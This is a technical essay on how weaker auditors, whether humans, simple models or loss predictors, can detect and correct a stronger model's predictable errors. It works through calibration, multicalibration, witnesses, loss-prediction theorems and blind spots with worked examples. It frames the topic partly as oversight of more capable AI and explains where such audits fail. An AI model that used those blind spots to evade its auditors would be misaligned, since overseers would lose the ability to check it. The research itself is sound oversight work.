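# How Weaker Models Can Predict the Errors and Losses of Stronger Ones

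## What does it mean to predict a stronger model's errors?

Predicting a stronger model's errors means identifying, before the outcomes are known, which of its predictions will be wrong and in which direction. The problem arises wherever people depend on a model that they could not have built. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neural network that screens X-rays, whose makers trained it on data from several hospitals. A single hospital that uses the network may have far less computing power than the makers, but it has its patients' histories and its doctors' observations. People who work on AI safety also care about the problem because they expect to oversee systems that outperform whatever they can check them with. Much of the theory, though, comes from work on other problems, by statisticians who asked how to judge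 a weather forecaster and computer scientists who asked whether a lending algorithm treats some group of borrowers unfairly.

Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and a checker with less training and a worse record reviews the forecasts. The checker could not do the forecaster's job, but she may notice that it rains more often than forecast whenever the wind has blown from the west for two days. If that pattern holds up, she can predict some of the forecaster's errors.

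### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article from a website that explains ideas in AI safety, calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if you cannot systematically predict its errors ahead of time. You may be sure that the agent's estimate is wrong, but you can't tell whether it is too high or too low. In Arbital's example, a superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. Similarly, the share price of a large company is sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which prices will move by 10% over the next month.

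The argument for expecting a very capable system to be efficient is that it could carry out whatever reasoning led you to the 10%, and would then have made the correction already. One commenter under the article turned this into a proof with two assumptions: that the system corrects any bias it can detect, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than humans can. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a system may be better than you at almost everything but lack one fact that you have. Another commenter objected that efficiency amounts to being smarter than the observer in every way, while most discussion of advanced AI concerns systems that are smarter in some ways. Most models that people would want to audit seem to me to be of the latter kind, so it is better to check for efficiency than to assume it.

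### Error, loss and noise

Write $x$ for a case (a patient, a day, a question) and $y$ for its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The strong model is a predictor $p$ that gives each case a probability $p(x)$ that $y = 1$. Behind the outcomes stands the true rate,

$$p^*(x) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid x),$$

which nobody observes. A patient either survives for five years or does not, and, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, point out, such events do not repeat. What a checker does observe is the residual, $y - p(x)$. A single residual reveals little, because a forecast of 0.7 leaves a residual of 0.3 or −0.7 however good it is. Over a large group of cases the chance part averages out, and the mean residual settles near the gap between the group's true rate and its mean prediction.

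A loss scores a prediction once the outcome is in. The usual choice is squared loss, $(y - p(x))^2$, whose average over many forecasts goes by the name of Brier score. Squared loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true rate is $q$ and the forecaster reports $v$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

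and $v = q$ makes it as small as it can be. Absolute loss, $|y - v|$, is not proper. With a true rate of 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects an absolute loss of 0.42, and one who reports 1 expects only 0.30, so exaggeration pays.

The formula for squared loss also separates the forecaster's error, $(v-q)^2$, from the noise that no forecast can remove, $q(1-q)$. If a forecaster gives 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin, the squared loss is 0.25 each time, all of it noise. A checker can predict that loss with complete confidence, even though the forecaster has made no error and she can't predict how the next toss will land.

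In practice the checker sees only the total loss. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that a large squared loss may mean that outcomes are random, or that they are deterministic but too complicated for the models at hand. Dwork and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half the individuals have a true rate of 1 and half have a true rate of 0, but no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is then the best that any efficient observer can do, although someone who could tell the halves apart would see that every prediction is off by 0.5.

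A predictor must tell cases apart before their outcomes are known. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical algorithm that predicts an 0.8 probability of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the predicted chance of rain was far too high on the days that turned out sunny. This is true, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

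### Calibration and the two-group example

The most obvious way to sort cases in advance is by the prediction itself. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it gives,

$$E[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over cases. On days with a 60% forecast, it rains 60% of the time. This is a weak demand. If wet and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who gives 0.5 every day is calibrated, and anyone with a calendar could do better.

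Suppose the strong model predicts 0.7 for everyone in a population. Half the people are in group A, whose true rate is 0.9, and half are in group B, whose true rate is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean residual | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Squared error of the probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
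| Expected squared loss | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The model is calibrated, since 70% of the people who receive a 0.7 have outcome 1, but its probability is off by 0.2 within each group. Group B's loss is more than twice group A's, and the whole difference is due to noise in the outcomes. A checker who looked for high losses would therefore flag group B and miss group A, where the prediction is just as wrong.

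Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a more extreme version, in which the true rates are 1 and 0 and every prediction is 0.5. They were concerned about fairness. A lender can stay perfectly calibrated by giving every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying, and as a result turn away the members who would have repaid.

### Tests, witnesses and multicalibration

A checker who can tell A from B needs a way to turn that knowledge into evidence. Call any party that looks for predictable errors an auditor. The auditor's tool is a test, a function $c$ of whatever features the auditor has, with values between −1 and 1. The auditor multiplies each residual by the value of the test and takes the average,

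$$E[\,c \cdot (y - p(x))\,].$$

If the average is clearly different from zero, the test is a witness, meaning it proves that the model's errors are predictable from those features. In the example, let $c$ be +1 on group A and −1 on group B. The average is ½(0.2) + ½(0.2) = 0.2, so $c$ is a witness of size 0.2. A test that depends on the prediction alone gives exactly zero here, because the model is calibrated.

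The strong model is multicalibrated with respect to a class $C$ of tests if none of them is a witness, that is, if

$$\max_{c \in C} \big|E[\,c \cdot (y - p(x))\,]\big| \le \alpha$$

for some small tolerance $\alpha$. The tests may use both the input and the prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who coined the term, stated the condition in terms of groups: the predictor must be calibrated within every group in a given collection, and the groups may overlap. The idea has a forerunner in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, which compares forecasts with outcomes separately on many chosen subsequences of days, such as the odd days or the even ones. Definitions still vary in detail. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) measures the bias at each prediction value and adds up the absolute amounts, so that an overestimate at 0.3 cannot cancel an underestimate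 at 0.8. Letting the test change sign with the prediction has the same effect.

The class of tests determines how demanding multicalibration is. If the class contains only a constant test, only the average prediction has to be right, but if it contains every possible function, only the true rate passes. For yes-or-no outcomes, multicalibration gives Arbital's informal idea a precise counterpart, in which a model is efficient relative to an auditor if it is multicalibrated with respect to the tests the auditor can carry out. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a witness is also needed to improve on the loss estimate implied by the model's own probabilities.

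### What a witness is worth

A witness does more than prove a fault, because the auditor can use it to repair the prediction. Suppose that a test $c$ has an average product with the residual of $\beta > 0$ (if the average is negative, use $-c$). Replace $p$ with $p + \beta c$. The squared loss then falls by

$$E[(y-p)^2] - E[(y-p-\beta c)^2] = 2\beta\,E[c(y-p)] - \beta^2 E[c^2]$$
$$\ge 2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2.$$

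The inequality holds because $c^2$ is never more than 1. If a corrected value lands outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end can only lower the loss further. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first used this argument for multicalibration, with groups in place of general tests, and Gollakota and colleagues give a short version of it.

In the two-group example β is 0.2, so the correction raises group A's prediction to 0.9 and lowers group B's to 0.5. The squared loss drops by β² = 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.17, and the remaining loss is all noise. A test that equals 1 on group A and 0 on group B also distinguishes the groups, but it has size 0.1, and the matching correction lowers the loss by only 0.015.

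Squared loss never exceeds 1, so a model can undergo at most 1/β² corrections of this kind before no witnesses of size β remain. The auditor needs outcomes for some past cases, though not many if the witness is large. With a hundred cases, the estimate of 0.2 in the example has a standard error of about 0.04.

Meteorologists routinely make similar corrections. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) applied a correction system designed for conventional, physics-based forecasts to AIFS, a neural network that generally outperforms a leading conventional model. The system also worked on the network's forecasts, with no change to its settings.

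An even simpler auditor uses only the prediction itself. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system for forecasting events whose probabilities were too close to 0.5. A formula that pushed them toward 0 or 1, without using any information about the questions, lowered the Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed formula of the same type, which turns 0.7 into about 0.81, to another set of AI forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A correction that works on one model may not work on another, so an auditor has to check it again for each model. The comparison does not prove that newer models have stopped hedging, because the forecasters and questions differed.

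### Ways of being weaker

An auditor can be weaker than the strong model in one or more of several ways. It may have too little computing power to reproduce the strong model's calculation, even from the same inputs. It may belong to a smaller class of models, as a linear regression does compared with a deep network. It may also have learned from less data or be less accurate.

An auditor can be less accurate than the strong model and still help correct its errors. In the two-group example, an auditor might forecast 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Both forecasts are too low by 0.3, and the auditor's expected squared loss is 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the strong model. But the forecasts distinguish the two groups, so a correction based on them can reduce the strong model's loss to 0.17.

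Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found the same pattern with people as the weaker party. Subjects looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best set of subjects was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph. The researchers had trained the algorithm to be multicalibrated with respect to shallow decision trees, so such trees should have been able to improve its predictions only slightly. Among photographs with similar predictions from the algorithm, the human guesses still correlated with the outcome.

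Alur and colleagues also compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for 29.6% of the patients. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without the condition but missed 16% of those with it. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, so some of this success may reflect shared habits of reading X-rays.

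Language models can complement each other in the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that strong models gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models were less similar, even after controlling for the difference in their accuracy.

 

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes part of the gain to knowledge that the weaker model had and the stronger one lacked.

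Alur and colleagues distinguish two sources of this kind of advantage. The weaker party may have information missing from the strong model's inputs, or it may apply a rule outside the strong model's class. The escape-room subjects could have had either advantage, because they saw whole photographs and the algorithm had only 33 features. The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the algorithms, so their advantage on those patients must have come from how they read the images. Enlarging the class of models removes this second advantage. If the class includes everything an efficient computation could extract from the inputs, an auditor with limited computing power can add something only if it has information the inputs lack.

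## When can a loss predictor beat the strong model's own estimate?

An auditor can check the strong model without guessing in advance which groups it gets wrong. The auditor trains a loss predictor, a second model that forecasts the strong model's loss on each case, and compares its forecasts with the losses implied by the strong model's own probabilities. People already train such models to choose which cases to label next or to send hard questions to a more capable system. Gollakota and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a loss predictor can beat the strong model's own estimate only if its features also supply a witness. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, which also show what kind of error a loss predictor will always miss.

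### The self-estimate and the advantage

Every probability implies an estimate of its own loss. If the strong model gives 0.7, its squared loss will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If 0.7 is also the true rate, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any proper loss $\ell(y, v)$, where $v$ is the prediction, this self-estimate is

$$H(v) = v\,\ell(1,v) + (1-v)\,\ell(0,v).$$

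With squared loss, $H(v) = v(1-v)$, which is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With log loss, $H$ is Shannon's entropy, which is why the literature uses the name "self-entropy predictor".

Anyone who can see the strong model's prediction can compute the self-estimate without any training, so it is a natural baseline. It is also fairly strong, because if the model is calibrated, its average self-estimate equals its average loss for every proper loss, and a loss predictor can improve on the self-estimate only by distinguishing between cases with the same prediction.

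Let $\phi$ stand for the features that the loss predictor uses, which always include the prediction $p(x)$, and let $f(\phi)$ be its forecast of the loss. Its advantage is the amount by which its mean squared error is lower than the self-estimate's:

$$\mathrm{adv}(f) = E\big[(\ell - H(p))^2\big] - E\big[(\ell - f(\phi))^2\big].$$

When the loss is squared loss, the strong model's squared error measures how far its prediction is from the outcome, and the loss predictor's squared error measures how far its prediction is from the strong model's squared error.

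*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The self-estimate is always zero, because a forecaster who is certain expects no loss. The actual squared loss averages 0.2. A loss predictor that gives 0.2 for every case lowers the mean squared error in predicting the loss from 0.2 to 0.16, an advantage of 0.04, although it uses no information about individual cases. This forecaster is badly calibrated, and such overconfidence is the easiest error for a loss predictor to detect.

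### Why losses reveal residuals

The outcome $y$ can only be 0 or 1, so for a given prediction $v$ the loss is $\ell(0,v)$ plus $y$ times the difference $\ell(1,v) - \ell(0,v)$. The self-estimate is the same expression with $v$ in place of $y$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\ell(y,v) - H(v) = (y - v)\,\big[\ell(1,v) - \ell(0,v)\big].$$

For a proper loss, the expression in square brackets is the slope of $H$ at $v$. To see why, keep the prediction at $v$ and let the true rate $q$ vary. The expected loss is a straight line in $q$, with slope $\ell(1,v) - \ell(0,v)$. The line meets the curve $H$ at $q = v$. It never falls below the curve, because $H(q)$ is the expected loss from reporting $q$ honestly and, with a proper loss, no other report does better. The line is therefore a tangent, and its slope is $H'(v)$. (If $H$ has a corner at $v$, several lines touch it there, and the loss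 determines which of them applies.) This gives the identity on which everything else in the theorem depends:

$$\ell(y, p(x)) - H(p(x)) = (y - p(x))\,H'(p(x)).$$

The self-estimate's error on a case is the residual multiplied by a number that depends only on the prediction. For squared loss, that number is $1 - 2p(x)$, which is −0.4 when the prediction is 0.7. If the outcome is 1, the residual is 0.3 and the loss is 0.12 lower than the self-estimate. If the outcome is 0, the residual is −0.7 and the loss is 0.28 higher.

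### From an advantage to a witness, and back

Suppose that a loss predictor has an advantage of $\alpha > 0$, and write $\delta = f(\phi) - H(p)$ for the difference between its forecast and the self-estimate. Expanding the square gives

$$\alpha = 2E[\delta\,(\ell - H(p))] - E[\delta^2]$$
$$\le 2E[\delta\,(\ell - H(p))] = 2E[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)].$$

The identity then implies that the test $c = \delta H'(p)$ has an average product with the residual of at least $\alpha/2$, which makes it a witness. If losses and forecasts of losses lie between 0 and 1, as Gollakota and colleagues assume, the test's values lie between −1 and 1. The auditor can compute the test from the loss predictor's features.

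For the other direction, suppose that the auditor has a function $\delta$ of its features, with values between −1 and 1, for which

$$E[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)] \ge \beta > 0.$$

Let the loss predictor's forecast be $H(p) + \beta\delta$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. The calculation is the same as for repairing a prediction with a witness, except that the auditor corrects the self-estimate instead of the probability. It gives an advantage of at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 E[\delta^2]$, which is never less than $\beta^2$.

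In the two-group example, the strong model gives everyone 0.7, while the true rates are 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A loss predictor that can tell the groups apart can predict each group's actual expected loss.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-estimate $H(p)$ | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Expected loss, used as forecast $f$ | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Difference $\delta$ | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Test $c = \delta H'(p)$ | +0.032 | −0.032 |
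| Mean residual | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| $c$ × mean residual | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

The self-estimate's mean squared error is 0.0336 and the loss predictor's is 0.0272, so the advantage is 0.0064. The loss predictor's remaining error comes from noise in the outcomes. The witness value is also 0.0064, twice the $\alpha/2$ that the proof guarantees, because the proof drops the term $E[\delta^2]$.

A witness of 0.0064 sounds negligible, but it is small only because the test's values are. Dividing the test by 0.032 turns it into +1 on group A and −1 on group B, which is a witness of size 0.2. The auditor can also read the corrected probability straight off the loss forecast, as

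$$p + \frac{f(\phi) - H(p)}{H'(p)}.$$

For group A, this is 0.7 + (−0.08)/(−0.4) = 0.9, the true rate. With squared loss, the prediction is too close to 0.5 if the expected loss is below the self-estimate, and either too close to 0 or 1 or on the wrong side of 0.5 if the expected loss is above it.

The witness $\delta$ that equals −1 on group A and +1 on group B can be turned into a loss predictor. Here $\beta$ is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the proof's construction forecasts losses of 0.13 and 0.29, which are exactly right. The advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064, which equals the guaranteed $\beta^2$, so the guarantee cannot be improved in general.

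The expansion implies that an auditor with limited data should estimate the witness value as well as the advantage. In this example, both have an expected size of 0.0064. With a hundred cases that the loss predictor did not train on, the standard error is about 0.0026 for the advantage but only 0.0013 for the witness value. An auditor could therefore easily miss the advantage in a sample that contains convincing evidence of the witness.

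### The two-sided bound

Gollakota and colleagues combine the two directions in their Theorem 4.1, which concerns a whole class $F$ of loss predictors, for example all decision trees of a certain depth. Each member $f$ gives rise to one test, and together these tests form the class

$$C = \{(f(\phi) - H(p))\,H'(p) : f \in F\}.$$

A second, larger class $F'$ contains every forecast of the form $(1-b)H(p) + b f(\phi)$, where $f$ is in $F$ and $b$ is between −1 and 1, with any value outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. The theorem says that

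$$\tfrac12 \max_{f \in F} \mathrm{adv}(f) \;\le\; \max_{c \in C} \big|E[c\,(y-p)]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{g \in F'} \mathrm{adv}(g)}.$$

If $F$ contains only the loss predictor from the table, the three quantities are 0.0032, 0.0064 and 0.08. The bounds are rather far apart, partly because of the square root and partly because the test's values are small.

The right-hand side needs the larger class because a loss predictor can depart from the self-estimate in the right direction and still do worse than it. Suppose it forecasts a loss of 0.01 for group A and 0.41 for group B. It correctly forecasts lower losses for A, but exaggerates the difference so much that its advantage is −0.008. The corresponding test still has an average product of 0.016 with the residual. If $F$ contains only this loss predictor, a witness exists even though nothing in $F$ beats the self-estimate. Mixing 40% of its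 forecast with 60% of the self-estimate gives 0.13 and 0.29, which achieves the full advantage of 0.0064. Negative values of $b$ cover loss predictors that are consistently wrong about the direction.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) apply the theorem to systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. They aim to bound the accuracy such a system loses by answering the wrong cases in terms of the best advantage within $F$, but the theorem supplies only a bound in terms of $F'$. They justify replacing $F'$ with $F$ by noting that $F'$ contains $F$. However, this means the maximum over $F'$ may be larger than the maximum over $F$, so the bound they want doesn't follow. The step is valid if $F$ already contains the mixtures, as linear regression does (leaving aside values outside the range) when $H(p)$ is one of its inputs.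 Flexible classes such as neural networks probably come close to containing them.

### The largest advantage that the features allow

The theorem compares advantages with witnesses, but the identity also gives an exact formula for the best advantage possible with a given set of features. Under mean squared error the best forecast is the average loss among cases with the same features. By the identity, this is

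$$E[\ell \mid \phi] = H(p) + H'(p)\,\big(E[y \mid \phi] - p\big).$$

The advantage of this forecast is its mean squared distance from the self-estimate, so

$$\max_f \mathrm{adv}(f) = E\Big[H'(p)^2\,\big(E[y \mid \phi] - p\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $E[y \mid \phi]$ is the rate of outcome 1 among cases that look the same to the auditor. Its distance from $p$ is the error the auditor could correct. If the auditor sees only the prediction, the formula gives zero for every calibrated model, so such a loss predictor cannot improve on the self-estimate. In the two-group example, the formula gives 0.4² × 0.2² = 0.0064, as before.

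Replacing $p$ with $E[y \mid \phi]$ would lower the strong model's squared loss by the average of $(E[y \mid \phi] - p)^2$. The loss predictor's advantage is the same average with each term weighted by $H'(p)^2$. With squared loss, the weight is 0.64 for a prediction of 0.9 but only 0.16 for 0.7 and 0.04 for 0.6. A small weight hardly matters in practice for cases that share a single prediction, such as those in the two-group example, because their losses are the outcomes on another scale and the weight shrinks the noise along with the signal. When predictions vary, however, errors in predictions near 0.5 contribute little, and a regression trained on all the losses together may fail to detect them.

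### Blind spots

When the model predicts exactly 0.5, the weight is zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half the cases have a true rate of 0.9, half have a true rate of 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5 for all of them. The model is calibrated, but each prediction is off by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16. The squared loss on each case is 0.25 whichever outcome occurs, and the model's self-estimate is also 0.25, so no loss predictor can beat it, even one with access to the true rates.

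If the model predicts 0.5 for every case, each loss equals its self-estimate, even if the model is miscalibrated and the event happens in 90% of cases. Gollakota and colleagues call such predictions blind spots. They occur where $H'(v) = 0$, meaning that both outcomes would bring the same loss. Near a blind spot, a loss predictor is informative in principle but hard to use. At a prediction of 0.52, $H'$ is −0.04, so if the auditor converts a loss forecast into a corrected probability, an error of 0.01 in the forecast becomes an error of 0.25 in the probability.

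An auditor might think of switching to log loss, the other loss in common use, but log loss has its blind spot at 0.5 as well. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several strictly proper losses with different blind spots. (A loss is strictly proper if the true probability is the only report that minimizes its expected value.) Such losses are easy to construct, because every concave function on the range from 0 to 1 is the self-estimate of some proper loss. Take, for example,

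$$\ell_2(y,v) = \tfrac12\big[(y-v)^2 + y\big],$$

which charges an extra ½ whenever the event happens, and halves the squared loss to keep the total between 0 and 1. The extra charge does not depend on the prediction, so the loss is still strictly proper. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, adding a linear term to $H$ in this way also leaves comparisons between forecasters unchanged. But the slope is now $H'(v) = 1 - v$, and the blind spot has moved from 0.5 to 1.

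In the example with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the self-estimate under this second loss is 0.375 for everyone. The actual expected losses are 0.575 in one half and 0.175 in the other. Both differ from the self-estimate by 0.2, so an auditor who can tell the halves apart has an advantage of 0.2² = 0.04. Under squared loss, the same auditor had no advantage.

Using both losses covers every possible prediction, because the two weights, $(1-2v)^2$ and $(1-v)^2$, always add up to at least 0.2, with the minimum at $v = 0.6$. By the formula for the best advantage, the mean squared error that the auditor's features could correct is at most five times the sum of the best advantages under the two losses. If both advantages are close to zero, those features can hardly improve the strong model at any prediction. This applies to the best loss predictors that the features allow, so an auditor whose own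 loss predictors are much worse cannot draw this conclusion.

The literature has other losses to offer. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a 2023 work on comparing forecasts, finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper loss to all others. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives formulas for the beta family, whose two parameters determine which predictions the loss is most sensitive to. Squared loss, up to a constant factor, has both parameters equal to 1. Raising the first to 2 gives

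$$\ell(1,v) = \tfrac16 - \tfrac{v^2}{2} + \tfrac{v^3}{3}, \qquad \ell(0,v) = \tfrac{v^3}{3},$$

and the two are equal at $v = 1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. That is different from 0.5, but close enough that predictions between the two would get little weight from either loss. An auditor who wants to cover all predictions should choose losses whose blind spots are well apart.

Some losses have no blind spot. If the extra penalty for the event is 2 instead of 1, the loss $(y-v)^2 + 2y$ has a slope of $3 - 2v$, which is never zero. A simpler choice is the 0–1 loss, which turns each prediction into a yes-or-no answer, with 0.5 counting as yes, and assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The self-estimate is then the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, and the slope is always 1 or −1. The best advantage equals the full correctable error, which is 0.04 in the two-group example and 0.16 in the example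 of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado. The 0–1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, which would make it a poor way to reward forecasters but doesn't matter for an audit.

Loss prediction works so well because, once the model's answer is known, a 0–1 loss is either the outcome or its opposite, so predicting the loss is the same as predicting the outcome. An auditor could just as easily train a model on the residuals instead. Loss prediction is more attractive if someone cares about a particular loss or has already trained a loss predictor for another purpose. Gollakota and colleagues also recommend it as a practical way to search for complicated witnesses, since any good regression software can do it.

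### What "not multicalibrated" means here

The theorem says that a loss predictor has an advantage if and only if the strong model is not multicalibrated with respect to the class $C$, in which every test is the difference between a loss forecast and the self-estimate, multiplied by $H'(p)$. Summaries of the theorem sometimes leave out the restriction to $C$, and the equivalence is not correct without it. If no test in $C$ has an average product with the residual larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, then no loss predictor in $F$ has an advantage larger than $2\varepsilon$. The same bound holds if the strong model passes every test in a larger class containing $C$.

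A witness outside $C$ implies nothing about the loss predictors in $F$. For example, loss predictors that use only a patient's age may have no advantage over a model that makes large errors for smokers. Rabanser and Papernot's proof has a second gap here, because they treat a test that compares two sets of cases as a member of $C$ on the grounds that its values lie between −1 and 1. $C$ need not contain every test with values in that range.

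An ordinary witness can be converted to the matching form if it does not depend on predictions near a blind spot. Suppose a test $c$ has an average product of $\beta$ with the residual and is zero wherever $H'(p)$ is smaller in absolute value than some $\tau > 0$. Then $\delta = \tau c / H'(p)$ stays between −1 and 1, and $\delta H'(p) = \tau c$. By the second half of the proof, some loss predictor then has an advantage of at least $\tau^2\beta^2$. For the two groups, this bound is 0.4² × 0.2², which is again 0.0064. However, $F'$ may not contain that loss predictor.

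A high loss is not suspicious in itself, because it can come entirely from noise. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected value of any proper loss into three parts: miscalibration, differences among cases that receive the same prediction, and noise that remains even with all the input features. In their example, the loss is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from giving the same prediction to cases with different true rates and 0.09 comes from noise. A perfect forecast for a fair coin has the same loss, all of it from noise.

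A loss that differs from the self-estimate is better evidence, but only when averaged over cases the auditor chose before seeing the outcomes. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.99 and it doesn't happen, the squared loss is 0.98, almost a hundred times the self-estimate of 0.0099, but this should happen once in every hundred such predictions even if the model is right. A loss below the self-estimate can be as informative as one above it, as with group A, whose loss was 0.13 against a self-estimate of 0.21.

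### Losses that are not proper

The identity holds for any loss that takes a probability as its input, even if it isn't proper, as with absolute loss. The proof still works with $\ell(1,v) - \ell(0,v)$ in place of $H'(v)$. With absolute loss, the self-estimate for a prediction of 0.7 is 0.42, while the expected losses are 0.34 for group A and 0.50 for group B. Both differ from the self-estimate by 0.08, so the advantage is again 0.08² = 0.0064.

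The problem is harder when the strong model gives only an action, such as "treat" or "do not treat", because there is no probability from which to compute a self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues get around this by asking whether the actions are what a sensible decision maker would choose given some probability. If so, the loss is a function of that hidden probability. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that such a loss is always proper, because a decision maker who picks the best action for a stated probability does best, on average, when that probability is true.

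This works when the model is swap-optimal, meaning that nobody could lower its expected loss by replacing every instance of one action with another. An image classifier is not swap-optimal if changing all its "cat" answers to "dog" would lower its expected loss. For each case, let the hidden probability be the rate of outcome 1 among all cases for which the model chose the same action. Gollakota and colleagues prove that the model is swap-optimal exactly when each of its actions is a best choice given the hidden probability. The auditor can estimate these probabilities from past outcomes and, if the model is not swap-optimal, make it so by replacing the actions that are not best choices.

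Gopalan and Hu consider a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a rainy day. The best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Suppose an app displays only "carry" or "leave", and it rains on 40% of the "carry" days and 4% of the "leave" days. Both rates are on the correct side of 10%, so the app is swap-optimal. The self-estimates are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "carry" and 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for "leave". If it rained on 15% of the "leave" days, the app would not be swap-optimal, because changing every "leave" to "carry" would lower the expected loss on those days from 0.135 to 0.085.

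Suppose an auditor with a barometer can divide the "leave" days into two equal halves, one where it never rains and one where it rains 8% of the time. The expected losses are 0 and 0.072, so the auditor can beat the self-estimate, and the hidden probability of 4% is wrong for both halves. But 8% is still below 10%, so the person should leave the umbrella at home on all of these days. With squared loss, a witness can always be used to lower the loss, but in a decision like this one, an auditor may predict the losses better without being able to prevent any of them. If the auditor could instead use the barometer to pick out a quarter of the "leave" days on which it rains 16% of the time, taking the umbrella on those days would cut their expected loss from 0.144 to 0.084.

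## What can a weaker auditor know that helps?

An auditor can only correct errors that its features distinguish. The barometer in the umbrella example helped because it separated days that looked the same on the app's display. Gollakota and colleagues sort a loss predictor's possible features into levels, and what the predictor's advantage proves depends on the level of features it uses. The strong model receives an input $i(x)$ about a case $x$, which usually doesn't contain everything there is to know about the case. For example, a model that screens X-rays receives the image but not the patient's history.

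| Features of the loss predictor | Example | What an advantage proves |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction $p(x)$ only | The model's 0.7 | The model is not calibrated |
| Prediction and input $i(x)$ | The X-ray itself | The model is not multicalibrated |
| These plus an internal representation | Activations in the network's last layers | The model is not multicalibrated for tests that use its own activations |
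| Prediction and input, plus outside information | A doctor's notes | The model is not multicalibrated for tests that use the notes |

An auditor that sees only the prediction can detect overconfidence but can't tell group A from group B. Gollakota and colleagues call the condition in the last two rows representation-aware multicalibration, which is the usual multicalibration condition with more features available to the tests. Activations give the auditor results it would otherwise have to compute, while a doctor's notes may contain facts that no computation on the X-ray could recover.

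### What the model's internal representation adds

A network computes its activations from the input, so they contain no information about the patient that isn't already in the X-ray. An auditor with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recompute them. Including the activations doesn't change $E[y \mid \phi]$ in the formula for the best possible advantage.

A weak auditor may still gain a lot from access to the model's internals. A linear regression on the raw pixels of an X-ray will probably find very little, but the same regression on the last layer's activations can use patterns that the model learned through a great deal of computing. Gollakota and colleagues note that this benefit shrinks as the auditor becomes more powerful.

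Querying the model can also reduce the computation an auditor needs. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. The auditor may have only past cases and their outcomes, may also have the model's predictions for those cases, may query the model on any case, or may read the model's code. Multicalibration corresponds to the second level. As an example of how queries help, suppose a model predicts whether the player to move can force a win in a board game without draws. The auditor knows the rules but can't look far ahead. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, so the auditor can list the legal moves and query the model on each resulting position. If the model is reliable with ten moves left, the auditor can work out the right answer with eleven left. If the model gives 0.5 for every position with eleven moves left, a test that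 equals +1 on wins and −1 on losses is a witness of size 0.5.

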